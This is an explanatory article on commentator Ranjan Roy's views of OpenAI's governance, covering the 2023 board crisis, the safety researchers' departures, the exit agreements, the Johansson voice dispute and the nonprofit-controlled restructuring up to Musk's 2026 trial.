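# Ranjan Roy on OpenAI's governance and for-profit restructuring after 2023

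## Who is Ranjan Roy, and how was OpenAI governed when he began commenting on its changes?

Ranjan Roy co-writes Margins, a newsletter about the technology business, and discusses the week's technology news with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on the Friday edition of Big Technology Podcast. They regularly discuss OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which has an unusual structure in that a charity controls it. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary.

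In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later. Since then, several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers have resigned, OpenAI has replaced its business arm with a more conventional kind of company, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, has taken it to trial over the change. Roy has traded bonds and currencies, sold lingerie and bought AI software, and this background explains a good deal of what he notices about OpenAI.

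### Roy's work and standpoint

Roy came from finance, and his partner at Margins, Can Duruk, is a software engineer who worked at Uber and Digg. They describe their subject as the business of the technology industry and the technology of business, with a slight leaning towards security and media.

Roy had the finance background, having spent seven years in emerging markets at Bank of America. He went to business school after the 2008 crisis and worked on the business side of the *Financial Times* from 2011 to 2013. He later ran small content and newsletter companies. In 2018 he joined Adore Me, an online lingerie brand that now belongs to Victoria's Secret, where he started using generative AI at work. Writing product descriptions had taken up whole working weeks every month, and by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Roy's team had automated it. *Building with words* (Weaver, 2025),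 an admiring profile on the website of Roy's present employer, quotes him recalling the test he applied: "Can we do something useful with it and actually make it work?"

Roy still asks that sort of question on the Friday edition of Big Technology Podcast, which gives him about an hour a week but rarely long on any one topic. The podcast is mainly an interview show, but Kantrowitz uses the Friday slot to run through the news, often covering a dozen topics. He reads out a story, offers a theory or something from his own reporting, and hands over to Roy. OpenAI's governance came up early on. The notes for Big Technology Podcast's *Elon Sues OpenAI, Should Sundar Stay?, RIP Apple Car* (2024), released on 1 March 2024 with Roy as the guest, begin with Musk's claim that OpenAI had breached its founding agreement. The notes only list topics, so they don't show what Roy thought.

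A transcript from March 2026 is better evidence of how Roy comments on OpenAI. The company had just shut down Sora, its video generator, to concentrate on coding and business customers before a possible stock-market listing. In Big Technology Podcast's *Why OpenAI Killed Sora, Did Apple Just Save Siri?, Meta’s Big Loss* (2026), Roy recalled taking prompts for Sora from his seven-year-old son, including a chicken and a horse running around a toilet bowl, and joked that this was perhaps not the market validation investors would be looking for. Kantrowitz then asked him who would win now that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were competing for the same customers.

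Roy thought OpenAI was making a mistake by going after business customers. Consumers were "still where they had the edge", he said, even if nobody had yet worked out how to make the consumer business profitable. OpenAI had 800 million users, was heading for a billion, and could show them advertisements. In his view, selling to companies meant competing with Microsoft, its largest backer, and copying Anthropic too late. Kantrowitz objected that the consumer and business markets were becoming harder to separate. An AI assistant that negotiates with your health insurer is a consumer product, he said, but it runs on the same technology as one that does office work. Roy agreed at once, but he still doubted the strategy and said he needed to see it in action.

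So Roy judges a company by its users, revenue and position against its rivals. These measures help in assessing whether OpenAI will prosper and what its investors and staff want. They help less in deciding whether a charity has kept to its purpose or whether an AI system is safe. Roy is neither a nonprofit lawyer nor a safety researcher, so his opinions on those matters are about as strong as the reasons he gives for them. Because he gives them in conversation, he sometimes partly retracts one in the next sentence. For example, he said on that same show that people had been "leaving Anthropic for dead" a year and a half earlier, then allowed that this might be an exaggeration.

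He also has a stake in the industry. The AI company WRITER named him its industry lead for retail in *Introducing our new industry leaders in financial services, healthcare, retail, and CPG* (dated 18 April 2025). The Org's career profile, *Ranjan Roy*, also shows him leaving Adore Me for WRITER that month. WRITER sells AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to large companies and trains its own models, so it competes with OpenAI for business customers. Roy acknowledged this interest on the March 2026 show, calling himself "self interested" when he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were not the only two companies in the race. If OpenAI took his advice to stick to consumers, his employer would face less competition. His reasons can be sound regardless of that motive, but listeners should know about it.

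The date of Roy's move matters because it determines which of his comments on OpenAI's governance he made while working for a competitor. He worked for a retailer when the safety researchers resigned in May 2024 and when the plan for a new company structure became public that September. He was already a WRITER customer, but he wasn't selling AI himself. By the time OpenAI completed its change of structure in October 2025, he had been at a competitor for six months.

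### A company under a charity

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn money and pay salaries, but it may not distribute profits to anyone, and its directors must use its assets for its charitable purpose. If they don't, the state attorney general can sue them. The founders wanted this form so that the need for a financial return would not steer the research, but it also meant they could ask backers only for donations. Backers had pledged $1 billion, but donations over the following years totaled about $130 million, and the computing needed to train large models kept getting more expensive.

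OpenAI responded in March 2019 by creating a capped-profit company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but the return on each stake was capped. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

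The founders thought that a company with AGI might earn more than any company ever had, and they wanted most of that wealth to go to the public. A cap of 100 times makes sense only if one takes this mission literally, since very few investments in history have returned that much.

Microsoft became the most important investor. It put in $1 billion in 2019 and agreed to a much larger investment in January 2023, reportedly $10 billion. It got no board seat, but it did get a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, and OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers. The licence did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had achieved it.

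The board had other powers just as large, which Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, described to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI’s gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. The board could fire the chief executive, and the nonprofit would collect all the profits once returns passed 100 times the investment. The law required OpenAI's directors to do what they could for its charitable mission, whereas directors of an ordinary company owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If OpenAI's directors judged that a profitable product endangered the mission, they could withdraw the product, and investors had agreed beforehand to accept this.

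In autumn 2023, six people held these powers. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders with no shares in the business: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

In 2025, OpenAI replaced its capped-profit business with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, requires the corporation's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its charter.

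How much this changes depends on the duties a company's directors already had. Directors of an ordinary business risk a shareholder lawsuit if they give up profit for the public good, and the new form protects them. In a business that already had to put its mission first, the new form weakens that duty, because directors must now balance the mission against investors' interests. They have wide discretion over how to do this. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue them for striking the balance badly, and in an unlisted company those shareholders need to hold at least 2% of the shares.

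A company's legal form doesn't by itself determine who appoints its directors or who gets the money. A charity can hold enough votes in a public benefit corporation to choose its whole board, but shares in such a company normally have no cap on returns. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that investors put $1 billion into a company with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and compare this with a public benefit corporation in which the charity owns a quarter of the shares.

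| Total profit paid out over the years | Charity's part under the cap | Charity's part with a quarter of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | nothing | $15 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $250 billion |

These calculations leave out employees' stakes, later investors with different caps, and the order in which OpenAI had agreed to repay people, but including them would not change the pattern. The charity does better with shares if OpenAI becomes a merely very successful company, and much worse if AGI brings in the sort of money the cap was meant for. Whether the exchange is fair therefore depends on how likely one thinks the second outcome is.

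### The board crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman, who resigned the same day. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* quoted the board's explanation that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but the directors gave no examples. By Sunday night Microsoft had hired Altman to lead a new AI venture, The New York Times' *Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman* (2023) reported. Some 700 employees, nearly the entire staff, signed a letter threatening to join him at Microsoft unless the board resigned. In *I’m on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board*, Willison (2023) said the letter damaged the picture of OpenAI's staff as "plucky independents who are building for humanity first". OpenAI reinstated Altman late on Tuesday. The episode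 description of *(Yet Another) Emergency Pod* (2023) lists Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, among the new directors. Only D'Angelo stayed on from the old board. Altman did not regain his board seat at first, and the new board promised an investigation. In *The Saga at OpenAI*, Hendrix (2023) wrote on 26 November that it was still unclear exactly why the board had acted.

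No transcript or Margins post has surfaced with Roy's view of the crisis at the time.

The nonprofit's legal powers were unchanged after the five days. It still controlled the business, and its new directors could dismiss Altman as the old ones had. But the staff and Microsoft had undone that dismissal within the week. They could do so because the nonprofit would have kept very little of what made OpenAI valuable. The researchers could leave, and Microsoft had a licence to the models and owned the computers they ran on. The employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Chan Loui later pointed out that nearly all the staff had moved from the nonprofit into the business in the years before, so few people were left to stand up for the nonprofit.

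Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reported a conventional wisdom that the board had overplayed its hand, which implies that a better-prepared board could have won. This is partly plausible, because the employees signed their letter without having heard any real case against Altman, and a board that had made one might have kept some of them. But it seems unlikely that any explanation would have kept most of them, since their shares were at risk and they had jobs waiting at Microsoft.

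The investigation ended in March 2024. The law firm that ran it concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board. When the leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety research began to leave two months later, nobody had tested the directors' power again, so it remained unknown whether the nonprofit could still overrule the business.

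## What did Roy say about the safety resignations and the Scarlett Johansson dispute?

Roy and Kantrowitz discussed both stories on the Friday editions of 17 and 24 May 2024, but no transcript of either has surfaced, so Roy's opinions on them are unknown. The show notes give little more than the questions. Big Technology Podcast's notes for the first episode list Ilya Sutskever's exit and the future of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI. The notes include an answer to only one question, whether the new ChatGPT was too flirty ("yes").

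The notes for the second episode, Big Technology Podcast's *Google’s Crazy AI Overviews, OpenAI’s Superalignment Drama, NVIDIA’s Unstoppable Run* (2024), include the question of whether OpenAI's safety team left because AI posed an immediate risk or because it didn't. The notes don't show which speaker favored which explanation, but the people who left said enough to test both.

### The end of the Superalignment team

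OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI more capable than people. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with alignment researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This was a large promise because, as the legal affairs site Lawfare pointed out, computing power was the company's main expense.

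Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o. During the board crisis, he had eventually signed the staff letter against the board he sat on. In his farewell message, he made no complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

Leike at first announced only "I resigned". He gave his reasons in a thread on the Friday, the day the first of the two episodes came out. He wrote that "safety culture and processes" had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported that day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, and his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

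By then the team no longer existed. OpenAI told the news site Axios that it had begun "weeks ago" to integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research teams (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Altman publicly replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do.

Unnamed sources soon supported Leike's complaint about computing power, telling Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although its total budget never came close to the promised 20%. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine. It is hard to see why a company that intended to keep the promise would turn down requests from a team so far below its allowance. A shortfall in the first year might not by itself mean that OpenAI had broken the promise, because the 20% was to be spread over four years, or about 5% a year if divided evenly.

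### What the exit agreements did to the evidence

Also on 17 May, Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. TechStuff's *Tech News* (2024), another technology podcast, covered the terms in the same week as Roy and Kantrowitz did.

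For many employees, these shares were worth far more than their savings. OpenAI wasn't publicly traded, so they could normally sell only in sales the company arranged. Its documents also let it exclude former employees from those sales, which could leave them with shares they couldn't sell.

Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to take back earned shares, was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained the provisions and his signature. He may have signed them without reading closely, but he was still responsible for the terms. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise.

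Until that week, therefore, a former safety researcher's silence was poor evidence that nothing was wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI's governance team in April, though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. He is a better witness than most, because people don't usually give up that much to keep the right to make a complaint they don't believe in.

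### Immediate danger or none?

None of the main figures described an immediate danger, even vaguely, once the agreements no longer bound them. If such a danger had made the researchers leave, one would expect at least one of them to have mentioned it. Three of them were worried about where the company was heading. Leike wanted more work on preparing for "the next generations of models" and thought OpenAI was not on course to be ready for them. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. William Saunders, who had left the Superalignment team earlier in the year, told Kantrowitz on the podcast that July that he had not wanted to end up working for the Titanic of AI.

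The safety staff also left gradually, whereas a single alarming discovery would more likely have made them leave together. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left, after what the magazine called a slow and steady exodus.

The opposite explanation, that the team left because there was no risk, partly fits OpenAI's behavior but not the researchers'. GPT-4o was mainly a faster and cheaper model, and the team had been preparing for AI far beyond it. An executive who thought such systems were decades away could reasonably have given the chips to the product teams. But Leike and Sutskever still took the problem seriously after they left. Leike went to Anthropic within two weeks to continue the same kind of research, and in June Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only declared product was to be a safe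 superintelligent AI.

So the question in the show notes leaves out the most likely answer, which is that the researchers expected danger later and thought OpenAI was preparing for it too slowly. This is least certain for Sutskever, who had voted to remove his chief executive and failed, and might have left regardless of what he thought of the company's safety work.

Informed people disagreed about whether the researchers were right to worry. Lawfare's article concluded that OpenAI had apparently stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. The newsletter Hyperdimensional was less sympathetic. Leike had written that OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company". Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* connected this with the safety scholar Sidney Dekker's warning that safety can turn from a duty felt by the people doing the work into paperwork owed to people who don't.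 The newsletter conceded that the comparison was imperfect, since Leike's team did core research rather than compliance. Leike was also asking for chips and attention, not more paperwork.

Kantrowitz gave his own opinion, not Roy's, that week in Big Technology's *OpenAI Wants To Get Big Fast, And Four More Takeaways*. He wrote that the industry was paying less attention to people worried about safety, and that AI's critics had partly sidelined themselves with "fanciful arguments and arrogance". He still expected safety to become more important as the technology improved. His timing was close to the researchers' own, though he had much less patience with how they argued.

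### The Sky voice

The dispute with the actress Scarlett Johansson began in September 2023, when Altman asked her to become a voice of ChatGPT. She considered it and declined. Later that month OpenAI launched spoken conversation in ChatGPT with five voices, including one called Sky. Two days before the GPT-4o demonstration in May 2024, Altman contacted Johansson's agent again and asked her to reconsider, but OpenAI held the demonstration before they had spoken.

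GPT-4o talked to OpenAI's employees on stage in the Sky voice, laughing and flirting. Many viewers thought of *Her*, the 2013 film in which a lonely man falls in love with an AI system voiced by Johansson. Altman encouraged the comparison by posting just the word "her" that day.

Johansson's lawyers sent OpenAI two letters asking how it had made the voice. Gerut (2024) reports in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel to deal* that OpenAI then said it would pause Sky, and that Johansson published her account hours later. In her statement, quoted by Grantham-Philips (2024) in *Scarlett Johansson says she’s ‘shocked, angered and in disbelief’ over Sam Altman*, she called the voice "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress, whom it had cast before anyone approached Johansson. Altman apologized to Johansson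 for not communicating better.

On 22 May, two days before the second episode, The Washington Post largely confirmed OpenAI's account, based on documents, recordings, and interviews with casting directors and the actress's agent. OpenAI had hired the actress in June 2023, according to Marketing AI Institute's summary, and the agent said the company had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her.

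The order in which OpenAI recorded the other actress and approached Johansson matters because a US federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that the singer Bette Midler could sue over an imitation of her voice. Ford's advertising agency had asked Midler to perform one of her songs in a commercial. After she refused, it hired one of her former backing singers and told the woman to sound as much like Midler as possible. Johansson's statement made OpenAI's conduct look much the same, but the resemblance mostly disappears if the company recorded the other actress first.

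This doesn't explain why Altman also wanted Johansson, or why he posted "her". Molla, in *OpenAI hired the actress who is not Scarlett Johansson to voice “Sky”*, suggested that he may have noticed the similarity and hoped to avoid trouble by hiring Johansson. That is a guess, but it fits the dates. OpenAI could also have chosen the Sky actress from many candidates because she reminded someone of the film, without telling her so. The Post's report therefore weakens any claim that OpenAI copied Johansson after she refused, but it has much less effect on the claim that OpenAI was happy to profit from the likeness.

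Alexandra Roberts, a law professor at Northeastern University, doubted that Johansson would sue. In a comment reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Didn't Copy Scarlett Johansson's Voice for ChatGPT, Records Show*, she said that OpenAI had stopped using the voice and that damages from a demonstration alone would be hard to show. Sky had been available in ChatGPT for eight months, so a lawsuit could have covered slightly more than the demonstration, though the flirtatious version was new.

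Roy and Kantrowitz's notes also list a wider question, whether there is any limit for the technology industry in taking other people's intellectual property. Sky is an odd example of this, because OpenAI paid the actress who voiced it and had her agreement. By contrast, it had trained its models on huge amounts of writing without asking the writers, and The New York Times was already suing it over that. The legal claims also differ, because copyright protects an article or a recording but not the sound of someone's voice. Johansson would have had to rely on her right to control the commercial use of her identity.

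On another podcast earlier that month, Altman had described a related thought experiment in which OpenAI paid 10,000 musicians to create music solely for training a model. He said the musicians he had asked about it could find no principled objection but still disliked the idea. Payment resolves whether a company has taken someone's work, but not whether it is acceptable for the product to sound like, or compete with, a person who never agreed to it. Johansson's complaint concerned the second issue.

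### The charge of dishonesty

Other commentators did link the two affairs. Fortune's report on the missing computing power cited the Johansson dispute as another reason to question OpenAI's public statements. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* said the old board's charge that Altman had not been consistently candid was worth revisiting after Johansson's account.

The link is weaker than it looked at the start of that week, because the records supported what OpenAI had said about casting Sky. The broken promise to the Superalignment team is better evidence for the charge. The exit agreements are probably the strongest evidence, since they stopped the people who knew most about the company from correcting it in public. They also bear directly on OpenAI's mission, because the nonprofit's directors could hardly judge whether the business was being careful with AGI if former safety staff risked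 their savings by speaking up.

On 4 June a group made up mostly of current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies in an open letter not to enforce such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, and to let people raise them anonymously. OpenAI replied that it believed in its scientific approach to risk and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that readers would interpret the letter according to what they already thought of the AI safety movement. Roy was back on the Friday edition that week. The notes for that episode, *Apple’s AI WWDC Approaches, Nvidia $3 Trillion, OpenAI Safety Concerns*, list the letter and then the question of whether the changing story about Altman was fair.

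The nonprofit's board had responded on 28 May by creating a safety and security committee, which had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and recommend changes to the full board. Its members included three outside directors and Altman, whose priorities had just led Leike to resign.

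## What did Roy say about the 2024 for-profit plan and the executives who left?

Roy and Kantrowitz discussed the plan and the departures on the Friday edition of 27 September 2024 and returned to OpenAI on the next three Fridays. No transcript of these episodes has surfaced, so Roy's opinions are unknown. The notes for the first episode, Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI’s Crazy Week, Meta’s New Orion AR Glasses, MKBHD’s Wallpaper App* (2024), list topics including whether the change was good for OpenAI, whether one can exist outside "the system", Altman's compensation, and "Elon Musk's revenge".

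### The plan as first reported

Reuters reported on 25 September 2024 that OpenAI was planning to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would keep a minority of the shares. The plan would also remove the cap on investors' returns and give Altman shares for the first time.

The plan combined two changes that OpenAI could have made separately. Removing the caps would change how the company paid its investors. Ending the nonprofit's control would take away its board's powers over the chief executive, the products and the declaration of AGI, because a minority shareholder could not use them without other shareholders' votes.

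OpenAI told Reuters that the nonprofit was core to its mission and would continue to exist. That left open what the nonprofit would do. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a critic of the plan, describes its intended role as generic grantmaking. A nonprofit with tens of billions of dollars could do a great deal of good through grants, but OpenAI's mission concerns how AGI turns out, and a grantmaker has much less influence over that than a board that can tell an AI company to stop.

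A charity can't give such power away, so the company would have had to pay for it. The price was hard to set because no market exists for control over a company that might build AGI. Chan Loui, the nonprofit law expert, also thought the charity needed a large and steady supply of cash, not just shares it couldn't sell for years. The summary of her interview, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI’s gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, cites a harsher critic who called the plan "the theft of at least the millennium".

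### Altman's shares and Musk's "revenge"

Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and his salary that year was about $76,000. Bloomberg now reported that the company was discussing a 7% stake for him. At the $150 billion valuation OpenAI was negotiating with investors, the stake would have been worth $10.5 billion. Altman told employees that talk of a giant stake was untrue. Bret Taylor, the chairman, said the board had discussed whether giving Altman equity would benefit the company and its mission, but hadn't discussed figures.

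There is a reasonable argument for paying Altman in shares, since investors like a chief executive to gain and lose with them, and many find it harder to understand one who works for almost nothing. But Altman also sat on the board of the charity that was being asked to give up control. Any shares he received would also leave less for the nonprofit, Microsoft, the employees and the other investors, who were about to divide the company. The Friday edition of 18 October covered how OpenAI and Microsoft were negotiating their stakes.

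OpenAI had published rules for this kind of conflict in 2019. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the business, and those who did couldn't vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman would therefore have had to stay out of the decisive vote. But he would still have been running the company that drew up the plan, and most of the directors voting on it had joined after the previous board failed to remove him.

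Musk's position is mixed too. He had sued OpenAI again in August, and a plan to end the nonprofit's control made his charge that it was abandoning its founding purpose much easier to believe. But he was a less convincing defender of that purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* describes his and Altman's conflicting accounts of how the for-profit business began. Musk said he had objected to the focus on profit, while Altman said Musk had agreed to it but wanted to be in charge. Emails that OpenAI published in March 2024 favor Altman's version, since they show Musk backing a 2018 proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. So Musk could be right about where OpenAI was heading even if he was never committed to nonprofit control.

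### The executives who left

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced her resignation on the day the plan became public. She had been at the company for six and a half years and said she wanted to "create the time and space" for her own exploration, as quoted in Techmeme Ride Home's *Thu. 09/26* (2024). Within hours, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced that they were leaving too.

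Two other senior people had stepped back in August. John Schulman, a co-founder, left for Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and do more technical work himself. He said OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research, which is quite different from what Leike had said in May. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took leave until the end of the year but returned in November.

Wojciech Zaremba, one of the few founders still working at OpenAI, posted a farewell to the three people who left in September. He compared their departures to the losses of medieval parents, who might see six of their eight children die. Wingfield counted 267 words in the post in *OpenAI’s Weird Week*.

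Many people connected the exits with the plan. The Friday edition's notes include the phrase "turmoil through the transformation", but they don't show who made the connection or how far Roy agreed. Altman denied any link at a conference in Turin the day after the exits were announced, saying the board had been considering a new structure for almost a year. He had already written that the three made their decisions independently, and that the timing of Murati's decision made it sensible to announce everything at once.

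That explains why the announcements came together, but not why three senior people wanted to leave at about the same time. The board's long deliberation doesn't help Altman's case much either. If the directors had been discussing the plan for a year, senior executives had probably heard about it well before the public did, so even the August departures could have been a reaction to it.

The executives' later career choices are better evidence for Altman. Murati founded an AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, as a public benefit corporation. Zoph co-founded it, and Schulman joined after a few months at Anthropic. In January 2026 Zoph returned to OpenAI, which had by then completed its restructuring. People who thought a for-profit company shouldn't build advanced AI would not have made these choices. None of the three who left in September blamed the plan at the time.

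The executives may still have left for a related reason. The Wall Street Journal podcast *The Big Changes Tearing OpenAI Apart* presented the departures and the for-profit decision as parts of a permanent change in the company's ethos. The newspaper had reported that staff testing GPT-4o for safety worked 20-hour days to meet the launch date. A research laboratory that turns into a consumer business will put more pressure on its researchers and want a structure that suits investors, which would explain both events without either causing the other. Altman's denial could then be accurate but leave out most of what people wanted to know.

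### The $6.6 billion and its condition

Despite all this, investors still backed OpenAI, which announced on 2 October that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Techmeme Ride Home's episode on the deal, *Thu. 10/03* (2024), said the round "basically broke all the records". The venture firm Thrive Capital led the round, and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank took part.

The investors bought notes that would later convert into shares, instead of buying ordinary shares. Reuters had reported before the deal closed that the conversion depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap. According to reports of the final terms, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't do this within two years. The Friday edition discussed this right on 4 October, according to the notes for Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI’s $6.6 Billion Fundraise, Meta’s Quiet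 Election, Imaginary AI Friends*.

The condition put pressure on OpenAI. The company expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, and at that rate the $6.6 billion would run out in about 16 months, before the deadline. To repay it, OpenAI would have to find new investors, who would know why the old ones were leaving and would probably want the same change of structure.

Investors would more likely have used their right to demand a lower price for their shares than forced a repayment, which might have bankrupted the company they had bought into. But even a lower price would have been expensive for OpenAI and would have hurt every employee with shares.

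The condition also affected the nonprofit's directors, who now had to decide whether a conversion served the mission knowing that a refusal could cost the business billions. They controlled the company that accepted the terms, so when OpenAI later cited investors' requirements, it was partly citing a promise it had made itself.

### Does a need for capital justify ending nonprofit control?

OpenAI made the argument itself in its December 2024 proposal, writing that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors putting in that much "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It is unknown whether Roy agreed, but this was the strongest reason to think the change would be good for OpenAI.

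OpenAI almost certainly needed the money. In financial documents obtained that October by The Information, a technology news site, the company projected losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2028. The new round would cover less than a sixth of that. Roy's future employer WRITER, which also trains its own models, raised $200 million that November, about 3% as much as OpenAI. The difference reflects OpenAI's decision to compete with Google and others to build the most capable models.

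The same documents used a measure of profit that left out the cost of training models. Kantrowitz listed the topic of the 11 October episode of *Big Technology Podcast* as "You don't exclude training costs from profitability statements!" The objection could have come from him, Roy or their guest, Cory Weinberg of The Information. It is sound because training is a recurring cost. OpenAI has to keep paying for new models as rivals release better ones every few months, so it was likely to need outside money for years.

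OpenAI had already raised more than $13 billion from Microsoft alone while the nonprofit was in charge, so investors didn't necessarily have to get control. Capitalisn't's *Profit or Purpose?* explains that everyone who held equity, including employees, had accepted the nonprofit's control and mission.

Investors in ordinary companies often accept something similar. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but has a majority of the votes. A charitable foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, with about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. Novo Nordisk is publicly traded and was Europe's most valuable company for part of 2024.

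The comparison isn't perfect. Zuckerberg loses billions if Meta's shares collapse, and Novo Nordisk's foundation relies on the company for its income. OpenAI's directors could legitimately sacrifice the whole business to the mission, and the board crisis had shown investors that they might act on this power. Investors might reasonably pay less for a stake in OpenAI because of that risk.

Investors who would pay less under nonprofit control might still have invested, though, and the loss to existing owners might have been bearable. At a valuation of $157 billion, $6.6 billion buys 4.2% of the company. If nonprofit control reduced the valuation by a quarter, the same money would buy 5.6%. Existing owners would lose another 1.4% of the company in that round and more in each later one. This could add up to a large sum, but a charity whose purpose is to see AGI go well might think control was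 worth it.

DeepMind is the main example on the other side, and it also bears on whether a company can exist outside "the system". Astral Codex Ten recounts how DeepMind, an AI laboratory with similar ideals about safety, hit a financial barrier and sold itself to Google. It later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google refused. An organization that needs billions of dollars evidently can't ignore the people who have them. But DeepMind had little left to bargain with after selling the whole company, whereas OpenAI had sold rights to profits and kept the votes, so it was in a much stronger position to decide what else to give up.

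In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, though the business would still become a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) called this a victory for critics, including Musk. SoftBank, which was leading a new round of up to $40 billion, went ahead with its investment. This suggests that investors could accept a charity in charge, since otherwise SoftBank should have withdrawn or at least demanded much better terms.

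OpenAI still planned to remove the caps. In a passage quoted by Mint, it said they had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies. That is a reasonable argument about investors' returns, since a company with strong rivals is less likely to earn the enormous profits the caps were designed to share. But it doesn't justify removing the nonprofit's control. Nor does it settle whether the caps had to go, because OpenAI could have raised them enough to satisfy new investors and still kept the nonprofit's claim on profits above them.

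## How did Roy judge the completed restructuring and the trial over it?

Roy thought Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had little to do with protecting a charity. He said so on the Friday edition of 8 May 2026, during the trial. The full transcript of that show is the best record of his opinions on OpenAI's governance. His opinions on the completed restructuring, the end of OpenAI's mission alignment team and the possible outcomes of the trial are unknown, because no transcripts have been found of the editions of 31 October 2025, 13 February 2026 and 1 May 2026.

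By the time the trial began, OpenAI had dropped the most disputed part of its 2024 plan, the end of the nonprofit's control.

### How the nonprofit kept control

Altman and Taylor announced the reversal on 5 May 2025, writing that the nonprofit controlled OpenAI and would continue to. In 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, Chan Loui said their statement left much to be worked out, including what being "in control" would mean. A charity can hold every vote in a company and still have little influence, for example if its directors also run the company.

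Critics had been pressing OpenAI for months. Twelve former employees had asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that nonprofit control had been central to OpenAI's success and should continue. One of them, former safety researcher Steven Adler, discussed the case on The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more power over the restructuring, because either could have sued to stop it. In September 2025, after the deaths of people who had been using ChatGPT, they also told OpenAI they were worried about safety.

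In late October both said they would not oppose the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted several conditions in return. The nonprofit alone appoints the new corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The safety and security committee, which Altman had left in 2024, belongs to the nonprofit and can stop the release of a model. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI also promised to stay in California and to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major governance changes.

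The new legal form weakens the directors' duty to the mission, but the rule on safety decisions restores part of it. The directors must still put the mission first when they decide whether a model is safe to release, while in decisions about prices or advertising they may now weigh it against profit.

| | Capped-profit company | Plan of September 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The nonprofit |
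| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| When the mission comes first | Always | Never automatically | In safety and security decisions |

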